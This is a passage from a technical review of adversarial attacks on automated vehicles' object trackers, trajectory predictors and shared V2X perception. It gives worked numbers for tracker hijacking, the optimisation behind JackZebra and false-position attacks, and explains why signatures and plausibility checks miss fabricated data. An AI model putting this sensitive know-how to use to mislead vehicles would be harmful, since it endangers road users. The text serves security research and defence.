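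An unknown detector could be a greater problem for the attacker, because the objects have to mislead it first. The only figures on this come from cameras. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed a camouflage pattern that makes a car, even a parked one, seem to cut in as the victim's viewing angle changes. The pattern shifted the car's box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres in the last frame on the detector they computed it for, but by at most 0.13 metres on other detectors. LiDAR detectors may differ less from one another, but neither study of objects around a parked car tested more than one.

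Once in place, the objects can affect every passing vehicle that runs the same software and comes close enough to the attack point. By the German audit team's criterion, this makes the attack more scalable than one that needs a specially driven car. The attack also falls under two rows of the team's table, road user detection and behaviour prediction. The objects act on the detection network, but boards placed at random failed in all 10 runs, and the attacker found effective positions only by checking how the detection errors affected the predictor's output.

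## Interfering with cameras and laser scanners to falsify a tracked path

Boards placed around a parked car have to mislead the detection network at the moment that matters for the forecast, and their effect fades soon afterwards. In tracker hijacking, the attacker shifts a car's detected position for only a few frames, but the tracker carries the error forward after the interference stops. The predictor then receives a false state history, even though the detection network is working normally again.

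### How a few false detections leave a false speed

A tracker typically stores a position $x$ and a speed $v$ for each object. In every frame it calculates where the object should be by now, then corrects this expected position $\hat{x}$ with the new detection $z$. For motion in one direction and frames $\Delta t$ apart, a simplified Kalman filter does this as follows:

$$\hat{x} = x + v\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \alpha\,(z - \hat{x}), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{\beta}{\Delta t}\,(z - \hat{x}).$$

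The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly a detection corrects the position and the speed. A detection to one side of the expected position therefore also changes the stored speed.

Before making a correction, the tracker checks whether the detection belongs to the object. Many trackers measure how much the detected box overlaps the expected one, as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If this overlap is too small, the tracker treats the detection as a different object.

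Suppose a parked car is 1.8 metres wide, the camera records 30 frames per second, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.5. For three frames, the attacker makes the detection network place the car 0.4 metres closer to the road than its expected position. These false boxes overlap the expected ones by 0.64, so the tracker accepts them.

| Frame | Expected position (m) | Detected position (m) | Overlap of expected box with real car | Stored position (m) | Stored speed (m/s) |
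|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 (false) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.64 (false) | 0.76 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 (false) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0 (correct) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.6 |

In the fourth frame the detection is correct again, but it overlaps the expected box by only 0.36, so the tracker rejects it. Without a matching detection, the old track continues towards the road at 3.6 metres per second and crosses a 3.7-metre lane in about a second. If the attacker had stopped after the first frame, the tracker would have accepted the next correct detection and cut the false speed from 1.2 to 0.48 metres per second.

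Two ordinary safeguards prolong the effect. A tracker tolerates missed detections by keeping an unmatched track for a while. It filters out false alarms by starting a new track only after several detections in a row. With settings of 60 and 6 frames, the false track would last two seconds, and the real car would be missing from the tracker's output for a fifth of a second.

### From recorded video to a simulated crash

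Jia, Lu and colleagues introduced tracker hijacking in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a 2019 preprint published in 2020 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They describe how the attack can make a parked car seem to move into the road, which may cause an emergency stop, or make a car ahead seem to leave the lane, which may cause the victim vehicle to run into it.

They tested both on 20 video clips selected from a random sample of 100 in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. In each clip, they altered the pixels in a small area on the back of one car, using knowledge of the detection network, YOLOv3. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average and almost always succeeded with three. An older attack that only erased the car from the detections succeeded at most 25% of the time with the same number of frames. It would have needed to work for 60 frames in a row to be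 sure of removing the car from the tracker's output.

Jia and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real car to an existing track once the attack stopped. They ran neither a predictor nor a planner, so they inferred the emergency stop and the crash from the false track.

Muller, Man and colleagues added physical tests in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022). Their attack, AttrackZone, projects patterns into the scene to take control of an object's bounding box. They report that it succeeded 92% of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. It targets Siamese trackers, which follow one chosen object by comparing its appearance from frame to frame. They list vehicle collisions among the consequences. In *ControlLoc* (2024), however, Ma, Wang and colleagues consider the effect on a complete driving system uncertain, since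 automated vehicles have to follow many objects at once and use a different kind of tracker.

Ma and colleagues' own attack uses a printed patch on the back of a car to suppress the car's real bounding box and create a similar one slightly to the side. Across four detection networks, four trackers and two datasets, it succeeded 98.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as Jia and colleagues' method. The near-perfect result in the 2019 study covered only cases where the altered pixels had produced the false detection in all three frames. The comparison suggests that producing this detection is the harder part of the attack.

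With the patch on a real car outdoors, the attack succeeded in 77.5% of tests on average. To study the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues ran the full Apollo software in the LGSVL simulator, where the average rate of collisions and unnecessary emergency stops was 81.3%. This is strong evidence that a hijacked track can affect a planner, although the crashes and stops occurred only in simulation. Ma (2025), presented at the security conference CCS, closely matches the text of *ControlLoc* and appears to be its peer-reviewed version.

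The attacker in *ControlLoc* has to know the detection network's structure and parameters, but not the tracker's, because trackers of this kind work in similar ways. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the attack as black-box. This understates the access the attacker needs, because the label fits only the tracker.

In a more recent attack, *Banshee* (2026), the attacker uses sound to disturb a camera on a gimbal, a motorised stabilising mount. The tracker then expects its target at a position closer to a neighbouring object, and switches to that object. Gimbals are common on drones, but car cameras are usually fixed to the body. *Banshee* is therefore further evidence of the weakness in trackers, but does not show a false forecast in a car.

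### False laser returns and other routes to the predictor

In laser spoofing, the attacker fires precisely timed pulses at the victim's LiDAR, which registers them as reflections. The false points can form a car that isn't there or hide a real one. Researchers have demonstrated this on certain scanners, according to the survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues. But an attacker can add only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and some newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the software can recognise false returns. Faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern scanner is still difficult, because a real object at that distance would return a dense cluster of points.

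A moving ghost car further away could avoid this limit, because the predictor extends its path towards the victim vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this more feasible than placing a ghost directly in front of the victim. However, they list laser spoofing of the tracker among the under-explored attacks, and they base their argument for it on an analysis of how errors spread rather than on an experiment.

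They did run a predictor, Trajectron++, in other tests on nuScenes recordings. Their software combined camera and LiDAR data to detect objects, then passed the results to a tracker and to the predictor. In one test, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the car's track and its history. The new track was too short for a forecast, so the predictor returned none for the car, which was still in plain view.

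In another test, they shifted the victim vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than 1 metre, an error that false satellite signals might cause. This displaced the paths the vehicle recorded for all other road users. In the example shown, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the victim. In both tests, the team inserted the error directly into the data, so the results show that such errors can reach the predictor, but not that an outsider could produce them on a road.

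### Why errors often fade before the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can corrupt a track but cannot directly corrupt a forecast. Tracker hijacking can succeed at a lower rate because the tracker fills in the frames where the attack fails. The attacker still needs several successful frames close together, and a printed patch can't adapt as the vehicles' movement changes the distance, viewing angle and light.

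The attacker also has to displace the box by the right amount. In the worked example, the tracker would reject a false box more than 0.6 metres from the expected position. A displacement of 0.1 metres would pass the check, but the attacker would have to maintain it for seven frames instead of three. Weather, sensor noise and obstructions make such precision difficult, and laser attacks also require the attacker to aim accurately at a moving scanner.

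Combining sensors is a further obstacle, because if a patch displaces a car in the camera image, the LiDAR may still locate it correctly. Most attacks on tracking assume that detection relies on cameras alone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues catalogue 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of them tested against software that combines sensors. Some attacks still work against such software, either by misleading both sensors at once or by making a false LiDAR result outweigh the camera's.

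In Apollo, an error can enter a track and still not affect the forecast. The software smooths tracks before prediction and may skip the forecast for an object that is moving too slowly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that Apollo would make no forecast for the parked car in Lou and colleagues' attack. Apollo also uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise predicts motion mainly from the lane. A hijacked track might pass the speed check because the tracker has already given it a false speed. The crashes and emergency stops in Ma and colleagues' simulations suggest that some hijacked tracks affect Apollo's planning.

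Researchers measured the effects on forecasts and driving using recordings and simulators, so the results don't establish how a vehicle in commercial service would respond. The survey covers research papers rather than incidents, so the fact that it reports no confirmed malicious use on public roads is weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Driving models without an object list

Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving models from their analysis of how errors spread. Such a model takes in camera images, the vehicle's speed and navigation instructions, and outputs waypoints for the vehicle's controller to follow. It may account for other road users without producing a list of them or a separate forecast for each.

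As with other sensor-fed prediction, a pattern in the camera image can change an end-to-end model's output without making any object appear to move, so the argument from the missing interface doesn't apply. However, the model may have no tracker to preserve a false speed after the pattern disappears, in which case the attacker has to keep influencing it as it replans. The attack changes the victim vehicle's own planned path, so it doesn't necessarily involve a false forecast of another road user.

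*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) showed an early version in the driving simulator CARLA. At an intersection, the attack made a vehicle take the turn the attacker chose instead of its own, without causing a collision or a traffic violation. Seven years later, researchers extended the idea to whole routes.

### JackZebra: steering a vehicle from the car in front

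*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that leads a vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car. A rear-facing camera records the victim's response, and a program selects the next image to keep the victim on the attacker's route.

The program computes the images in advance, one for each of five steering directions. In simplified notation, it solves

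$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{c}\; L\big(y^*, f(V, \delta, c)\big),$$

where $f$ is the driving model, $V$ a recorded camera view, $\delta$ the image on the screen and $y^*$ the path the attacker wants. $L$ measures how far the model's output is from that path, and $c$ stands for limited changes to the background and the navigation signals. The program alternates between improving the image and making the surroundings as unfavourable to it as possible, so that the image also works in conditions that differ from the recordings.

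Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA on two published driving models: SimLingo, which builds on a language model that also processes images, and TCP, a smaller network. They counted a run as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit.

| Intersections on the attacker's route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
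| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

After the image changed, the steering moved in the intended direction about 73% of the time with SimLingo and 78% with TCP. The high success rate therefore depends on repeated correction as well as on the individual images. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the two vehicles, and narrow roads. Across 14 combinations of weather and light on one route, the attack failed twice in heavy rain and once when low sun reflected off the attacker's car.

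For their simulator tests, Sun and colleagues don't report how often the victim would have followed the same car with a blank screen. A driving model might tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the images.

The physical test avoids part of this problem because the images had to produce different steering angles. It used a small Donkey Car indoors, with a phone as the screen on the car in front. The victim car's instruction was always to go straight. In the first of two settings, its steering averaged 20.5 degrees left with the "left" image and 13.1 degrees right with the "right" image, compared with 1.4 degrees right without an attack. This shows that the images can steer a physical vehicle, but not that they can divert one from a navigation route on a public road. Sun and colleagues mention commercial robotaxi services such as Waymo One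 and Baidu's Apollo Go as motivation, but tested none of them.

JackZebra needs no write access, and the attacker doesn't see the model's outputs or the victim's planned route during the attack. But preparing the images for the main test required the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues say an attacker could obtain the parameters from the car's make and model, but they don't demonstrate this for any commercial vehicle.

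They also tested images computed for one version of TCP on two others with a modified design, one of which had received additional training. One of these models followed all four of the attacker's routes to the end. The other completed two and covered 89% and 79% of the other two. All three versions use the same type of image-processing network, so the test is closer to attacking a car after a software update than to attacking a carmaker's unknown model.

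## False data sent by other vehicles

The attacks described so far work through the victim vehicle's own sensors. Some vehicles also exchange data by radio with other vehicles and roadside equipment through vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. A V2X message can describe a road user that the receiver's sensors can't see, such as a cyclist behind a lorry, but the receiver is relying on data from an unknown sender. An attacker can exploit this from outside the victim vehicle, but needs valid credentials for the sharing scheme or control of a vehicle that has them.

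### From a radio message to a forecast

The simplest V2X message contains the sender's own position, speed and direction of travel. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Features* (2025), a specification from an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations, recommends that a vehicle also send its predicted path if its software has computed one. If a receiver used that path instead of making its own forecast, a dishonest sender could send a false path and wouldn't need to mislead a predictor.

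In collaborative perception, vehicles also share what their sensors pick up about other road users. In early fusion, they send raw laser points, which the receiver adds to its own before running its detection network. In late fusion, they send lists of detected objects. In intermediate fusion, they send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a detection network computes from the laser points before it outputs any objects. A feature map takes less bandwidth than raw points and keeps more information than a list of objects.

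In each case, the receiver ends up with a single list of boxes, and the tracker and predictor process every box the same way, regardless of whose data it came from. The argument that outsiders have no interface to the predictor's input fails here, because the victim's own software adds their data to that input by design.

### Ghost cars and missing cars

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024), Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested whether one vehicle sending false data can add a car to the victim's list or remove one. The table gives their success rates in simulated traffic, with 300 scenes for each aim.

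| What the vehicles share | Ghost car added | Real car removed |
|---|---|---|
| Laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Adding a nonexistent car counted as a success if the false box overlapped the intended location at all, which is a lenient criterion. When vehicles share object lists, an attacker can easily add a car by sending a false box. Removing a real car almost always fails because the attacker can omit it from his own list but not from other vehicles' lists.

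The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and replayed it with the attack added. In one scene, the victim was turning right more than 30 metres from the attacker, who was too far away to fake a car directly in front of the victim. The attacker instead faked a moving car whose path would block the turn. The fake car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and the Apollo software stopped the victim to give way. In another scene, the attack hid a car approaching from behind until it was too late to avoid it, and Apollo reported a collision.

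To detect such attacks, the team proposed that vehicles also exchange maps marking areas as free, occupied or unknown. A ghost car covers about 10 square metres, so it conflicts with the map of any honest vehicle that marks the same area as free. The check, called CAD, detected 91.5% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

### Shifting a real car by half a metre

A small shift in the position of a real car creates much less conflict than a ghost car. If a car 4 metres long appears 0.5 metres to one side of its true position, the false box covers only about 2 square metres of free road. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack based on such shifts. Two of its authors, Qingzhao Zhang and Morley Mao, also worked on the ghost-car study and the first driving attack.

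The attack involves three vehicles: the attacker's vehicle, the victim, and the target, which is an ordinary car near the victim, usually in the next lane. In a "move-in" attack, the attacker falsifies the target's position so that the target seems to be moving into the victim's lane. In a "move-out" attack, the attacker makes a car that is in the victim's way seem to be out of it.

The shift never exceeds 0.5 metres from the target's true position in any frame, but the danger comes from the false speed it creates. If the attacker shifts the target by 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 metres in three frames a tenth of a second apart, the target seems to drift sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. A constant-velocity forecast that extends this drift for two seconds puts the car 3.8 metres to the side, about one lane over. A tracker would smooth away only part of the drift.

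The attacker repeats four steps in every frame. He observes the traffic with his own sensors, forecasts how it will develop, plans the remaining false positions, and sends the data for the current one. To choose a target, he ranks the cars near the victim by their distance and sideways offset. For the planning step, he solves

$$\min_{\tilde{T}}\; d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\tilde{T}),\, \mathrm{Pred}(T_V)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{T}_i - T_i \rVert \le 0.5\ \text{m in every frame } i,$$

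where $T$ is the target's true path, $\tilde{T}$ the false one and $T_V$ the victim's path. The distance $d$ is between the two forecasts. The attacker doesn't know the victim's tracker or predictor, so $\mathrm{Pred}$ is a surrogate model, as in some driving attacks.

The attacker also has to make the victim's detection network report the planned position. Zhang, Zhang and Mao focus on feature maps, where this is hardest. Their program simulates the laser points the target would reflect from the false position and converts them into features, which a small neural network then corrects for the scene. Honest vehicles that see the target in its true place contribute features of similar strength, so the attacker has to amplify the false features to outweigh them. In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the resulting box and the intended one had an overlap score above 0.5 in 75%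 to 94% of cases.

### How often the forecast became dangerous

The main tests lasted three frames and used the AB3DMOT tracker. They covered 102 cases from OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and 45 from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by instrumented vehicles. The team called a case dangerous if the forecast put the target within 3 metres of the victim. The table's columns show what the attacker knew about the victim's predictor.

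| Detection network and data | Parameters known | Queries only | Surrogate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from the simulated data. On the real recordings, the attack produced a dangerous forecast in only three to five cases, probably in part because the target was further from the victim. Without an attack, the forecast distance between them was about 7 metres in the real recordings and about 4.6 metres in the simulated ones.

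The simulated results also need some caution. The centres of cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are less than 4 metres apart, so a forecast doesn't have to move far to cross the 3-metre line. The paper doesn't report how many forecasts crossed it without an attack. The 102 cases come from only 13 traffic scenarios, so many resemble one another.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao also report an average ADE of nearly 10 metres when the attacker knows the predictor's parameters. However, they report a median of about 3 metres for the attack's actual results and about 9 metres for the planned false paths, so the average may depend on a few extreme cases. Many of the errors were also in a harmless direction. In the AttFusion simulations with known parameters, the closest predicted distance between target and victim fell by only 0.23 metres on average.

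When the attacker planned with the predictor GRIP++ as a surrogate and the victim used Trajectron++, the share of dangerous forecasts was about as high as when the attacker knew the victim's predictor. By contrast, very little of the first driving attack's effect carried over to Trajectron++. Zhang, Zhang and Mao attribute their result to the false track, which they say leads to unsafe forecasts whichever predictor is used. This is plausible, since any predictor has to account for a steady sideways drift. But Trajectron++ also made larger errors than GRIP++ without an attack, which may explain some of the dangerous forecasts. The test changed only the predictor, so it doesn't show what would happen with an unfamiliar tracker.

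### Braking in simulation

The team ran the attack in the CARLA simulator, where the victim could react, to test whether the false forecasts change how a vehicle drives. In the move-in test, the victim braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads. It slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. Passengers would certainly notice this deceleration of 3.25 m/s², but it is far gentler than an emergency stop.

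In the move-out test, a stopped car jutted slightly into the victim's lane, and the attacker made the car appear to be outside the lane. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and in two examples it hit the stopped car at 12 to 14 km/h.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because only his vehicle shared data with the victim and no data from an honest third vehicle could contradict his. The team also mentions a search that picked out roads where the attack worked, and says the victim didn't always brake there in repeat runs. The success rate of 9 out of 12 may therefore be higher than an attacker could expect on roads he hadn't tested. Other attempts failed because the tracker absorbed the shift, because the target was crossing at a right angle, or because the apparent cut-in was too far ahead for the planner to react.

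### Why a valid signature doesn't help

V2X standards protect messages with digital signatures. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses the sender's certificate to check that the holder of that key sent exactly this message. A valid signature therefore shows that the sender has credentials and that the message wasn't changed on the way, but not that its content is true. In these attacks, the attacker's vehicle signs a message that already contains a false position, so the signature is valid.

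The European specification by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium adds plausibility checks, but they have gaps. The vehicle whose sensors detected an object must check that the detection is plausible before sharing it, but an attacker who controls that vehicle can skip the check. The specification also recommends that receivers be able to check whether other vehicles' reported motion is plausible and notify a Misbehaviour Authority if it is not. This check covers the sender's own position, speed and heading, which the attacker in the 2026 study can report correctly because he lies only about a third car.

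An attacker could obtain credentials by buying a car that already has them. He would then have to alter the car's data before the car signs it, which requires write access to his own vehicle but not to the victim's. Both fabrication studies assume he can do this, and neither demonstrates it on a production car. Secure hardware could make it harder, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider the added delay too long for real-time sharing.

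The attack on feature maps also requires the detection network's parameters. If every vehicle in the scheme runs the same network, the attacker can read the parameters from his own copy. If carmakers use different networks, their vehicles need a common format for features. In a test with one such format, HEAL, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases even though the victim's network differed from the attacker's.

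### Checking shared data against the vehicle's own sensors

A receiving vehicle can check shared data against its own sensor data. This works well against a ghost car placed in plain view, but not against one placed behind a lorry, because the receiver's sensors can't see there. CAD partly solves this by using other vehicles' maps, provided that at least one honest vehicle sees the area.

False data about a visible car is hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Vehicles don't scan at the same instant, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Software can correct for this, but never perfectly, so a check has to tolerate some disagreement and can miss a false shift of half a metre in the car's position.

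Zhang, Zhang and Mao set each defence to raise false alarms in 5% of cases without an attack. A defence that guessed at random would then also detect 5% of attacks. CAD detected the three-frame attack in 5% to 13% of cases. Two other defences, LUCIA and MADE, detected it in 4% to 9%, because they compare whole feature maps and the attack alters only a tiny part of the map.

The team's defence, PoseGuard, checks only cars whose forecast paths come close to the victim's. If the shared data and the victim's sensor data do not match for one of these cars, PoseGuard compares the vehicles' features in the small area around it. This comparison detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in the simulated data and about half in the real recordings. At ten frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean a false alarm every two seconds for each car that reaches this comparison, though the earlier steps would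 exclude most cars.

PoseGuard mainly detects amplification of the attacker's features. Without amplification, its detection rate in the simulated single-frame tests was only 9% to 15%, while the attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard might accept that lower success rate. The team doesn't report whether the weaker attack would still make the victim brake.

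A simpler defence would be for the victim to ignore shared data about any car it can see clearly. This should stop the attack, since the target is always close to the victim and usually in view. But the victim would need a reliable way to determine when its own view is good enough, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao describe this as an open problem.

### Shared perception on public roads

V2X radio is already in use, mostly for warnings. More than two million Volkswagens have the company's Car2X system, according to Autocar's *The VW ‘swarm’ tech used by two million cars that spots danger*. The system warns of hazards such as emergency braking ahead, and with the driver-assistance system Travel Assist it could slow the car for a queue that isn't yet visible. A false warning might therefore slow such a car, but this would not involve a false forecast of another road user's path. Cars with direct V2X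 radio have been available in China since 2020, according to the industry association 5GAA (2025), but New Atlas' *Canyon’s new ebike puts serious V2X safety smarts on 2 wheels* calls the technology relatively uncommon in consumer vehicles.

A 2021 presentation by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium lists the sharing of detected objects under "Day 2", a later stage of deployment, and shows the receiving car warning its driver. ETSI published the European standard, *Collective Perception Service*, in 2023, but the consortium's description of its work still refers to deployment of "Day 1" services. Autotalks, which makes V2X chips, says deployment of the standard message for shared objects is planned to start only towards the end of the decade.

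In March 2026, the car-parts maker Aptiv presented a demonstration in Barcelona that is the closest recent example to the researchers' scenario. One vehicle sends its sensor data over a mobile network to another, whose software treats the data as "virtual sensor input" and combines it with data from its own sensors. Aptiv calls this a proof of concept. 5GAA (2026) also lists cooperative perception among the demonstrations for an industry event in Gothenburg.

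None of these organisations describes a production vehicle that feeds shared objects into its predictor on public roads. There may be exceptions, for example in China or among shuttles that receive data from roadside sensors, but the attack currently threatens planned systems more than cars in everyday use.

This could change, because the consortium's 2025 specification provides for passing received information to automated driving systems, although carmakers don't have to implement this. Because the European standard uses descriptions of detected objects rather than feature maps, an attacker could then send a false description directly, without knowing anyone's detection network.

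## Access to the vehicle's software, map or training data

An attacker with write access can put any value into the predictor's input without having to drive along a computed path, place boards beside a car or send false radio messages. Researchers often change the input directly in their experiments too, so their results show how the predictor reacts to false input but not how an attacker would deliver it.

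### Changing each input in turn

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues changed the inputs of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer one at a time. They worked at the programming interface, which is the function that other software calls to get a forecast. The inputs were the state histories, an image of the map and, for Trajectron++, a graph of which road users influence one another. They measured the sensitivity to each input as the relative increase in error:

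$$c = \frac{\mathrm{ADE}' - \mathrm{ADE}}{\mathrm{ADE}}.$$

ADE is the error with the original inputs, and ADE′ is the error after one of them changes. A value of 1, or 100%, means the error doubled. The team tried random noise, constant values, zeros and changes computed from the model's gradients. They ranked one input above another only if its lower quartile, median and upper quartile were all higher.

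Both predictors were far more sensitive to the state histories than to any other input. Changing the histories raised the error by an average of 17,200% for Trajectron++ and about 12,600% for AgentFormer. Almost all of the effect came from the latest position and velocity, which fits Lou and colleagues' finding that the latest state matters most.

However, these percentages come from very large changes, each equal to half the input's range in the dataset, or 40 metres for a position and 15 metres per second for a velocity. Trajectron++ starts its motion model from the latest position and velocity, and AgentFormer uses the latest position to convert its output back to map coordinates. A 40-metre error in that position therefore shifts the whole forecast by 40 metres, which alone would raise the ADE by about 7,900% for a forecast with an ordinary error of 0.5 metres. The constant-velocity model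 would do no better, so the result is little evidence about neural networks in particular. When the team left the starting values of Trajectron++ unchanged, the median increase from changing the history was only 83%, slightly less than the 86% from changing the map image.

The map image is the more interesting result, because much smaller changes had an effect there. The team used the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single step of projected gradient descent:

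$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J.$$

Here $x$ is the map image, $J$ is the loss that the model minimises in training, and $\varepsilon$ is the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the median increase in error was 17.8% for Trajectron++ and 17.3% for AgentFormer. At 0.1, the medians were 162% and 112%. In one scene, a change of 0.025 raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 1.34 to 4.79 metres. Gibson and colleagues suspect that many tiny changes add up because the image has so many pixels. They trained both predictors only on the small "mini" edition of nuScenes, so predictors trained on more data might be less affected.

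To test whether such errors affect the planner, the team used a recorded scene in which an automated vehicle follows another car at 17.6 m/s (63 km/h). After an attack on the map image, the forecast positions of the car ahead bunched together, and the planner planned to stop at once. But this attack set $\varepsilon$ to 20, which is 2,000 times the change of 0.01 and 20 times the full range of a pixel. No valid map image contains such values, so the test doesn't show that an unnoticeable change to the map can stop a vehicle. The planner was also very simple, with no limit on braking, so it could plan to stand still from one step to the next. A real car would need about 20 metres to stop from that speed.

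### What "without internal access" leaves out

Gibson and colleagues write that their analysis covers attacks that a user can make "without internal access to the model", such as false radio messages and attacks on the vehicle's sensors. The phrase is accurate in that the attacker changes only the model's inputs, not the network itself. However, someone outside the vehicle could not necessarily carry out every attack in the study.

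Attacks that use the fast gradient sign method require knowledge of the model, because they use the gradient $\nabla_x J$ of the loss $J$. An attacker would also have to estimate the path the road user later takes, because $J$ compares the forecast with that path. Attacks that use noise, constants or zeros require neither knowledge of the model nor this estimate.

All of the attacks need a way to deliver the values. Only software inside the vehicle calls the prediction function, so an attacker needs write access to set an input to an exact number, unless an outside route can produce the same number. Such routes exist for the state histories, but they are imprecise. A hijacked track or a false radio message can give a car a false speed, though the tracker may smooth part of the error away. The vehicle's software draws the map image from a stored map, so nothing an attacker does to a parked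 car or transmits about another vehicle will change the image's pixels by 0.01.

### False maps

Zheng and colleagues studied an attacker who alters the map before the victim vehicle downloads it. They tested the attack on nuScenes with four predictors. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take the map as an image, while PGP and LaPred take it as a list of points along the lanes.

An attacker with the predictor's parameters could either make small changes to the whole map or switch up to 50 pixels in a 100 by 100 image between 0 and 1. The small changes were at most 0.03 per pixel for images and 1 metre per coordinate for lane points. An attacker with only query access used particle swarm optimisation to place two patches on the image or to shift the lane points. The table gives the ADE in metres.

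| Predictor | No attack | Small changes, parameters known | Switched pixels, parameters known | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | 0.94 | 1.61 | not applicable | 1.26 |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.73 | not applicable | 1.41 |

With knowledge of the parameters, the small changes raised the ADE by 42% to 87%, compared with 14% to 34% for attacks that used only queries. The query-only attacks were limited to about 1,500 queries for an image and 10,000 for a list of points. Each predictor returned ten candidate paths, and the team scored only the one closest to the true path, so the increases show that even the best candidate became less accurate.

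The largest errors for the image-based predictors came from changes that a map file probably couldn't store. Zheng and colleagues point out that map images are usually stored with only two values per pixel, which would rule out a change of 0.03. The attacker would need write access to the vehicle to alter the image after it was loaded. The same applies to the changes of 0.01 in the Berkeley study. Switched pixels and shifted lane points could be stored in a file.

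Timing is a greater problem, because the program computed a separate perturbation for each road user at each moment, using its history and later path. An attacker with access to a map server has to choose one change before knowing which cars will pass and how they will be moving. The study doesn't test whether a single altered map would mislead the forecasts for all of them.

Both studies also stress that the changes are hard to see, but people seldom look at a vehicle's map data. A digital signature from the map's publisher would expose a change to even one pixel, unless the attacker made it before the publisher signed the file.

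Zheng and colleagues found that simple filtering removed much of the effect. In a ten-scene test, a filter for details smaller than three by three pixels lowered the ADE of Trajectron++ under attack from 2.05 to 1.32 metres, compared with 1.31 metres without an attack. Smoothing the lane points helped PGP less, lowering its ADE under attack from 1.35 to 1.12 metres, compared with 0.80 metres without an attack. The attacker in these tests did not adapt the attack to the filtering.

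An attacker could alter a map through the carmaker's servers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets cybersecurity rules for vehicle approval, lists three ways into them: staff abusing their privileges, outsiders breaking in over the internet, and outsiders gaining physical access to the machines. A company that supplies the map could alter it even more easily. Each of these attackers could reach many vehicles without entering any of them, so a map attack would scale far better than a driving attack. But the planner normally uses the map too, so someone who can alter it might simply move a lane or delete a stop line, which requires no knowledge of the predictor.

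### Getting into the vehicle

To change the predictor's other inputs, an intruder first needs an entry point. The entry points listed in the UN regulation include mobile and short-range radio connections, third-party apps, USB and diagnostic ports, the update system, and owners or mechanics who unwittingly install malware. The entertainment system has many of these connections, but it usually sits on a different network from the driving functions, with a gateway that filters traffic between them. The intruder must get past the gateway, find the computer that runs the predictor, and replace values there several times a second, because each new sensor frame overwrites the old ones.

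In the best-known case of such a break-in, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek entered a Jeep Cherokee through the mobile connection of its entertainment system. They rewrote the software of a chip that linked this system to the vehicle's internal network, which let them send commands to other components. While a journalist was driving the car on a motorway, they cut the transmission, and later, at low speed, disabled the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The route resembles the one in Dede and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, but the Jeep had no trajectory predictor to attack.

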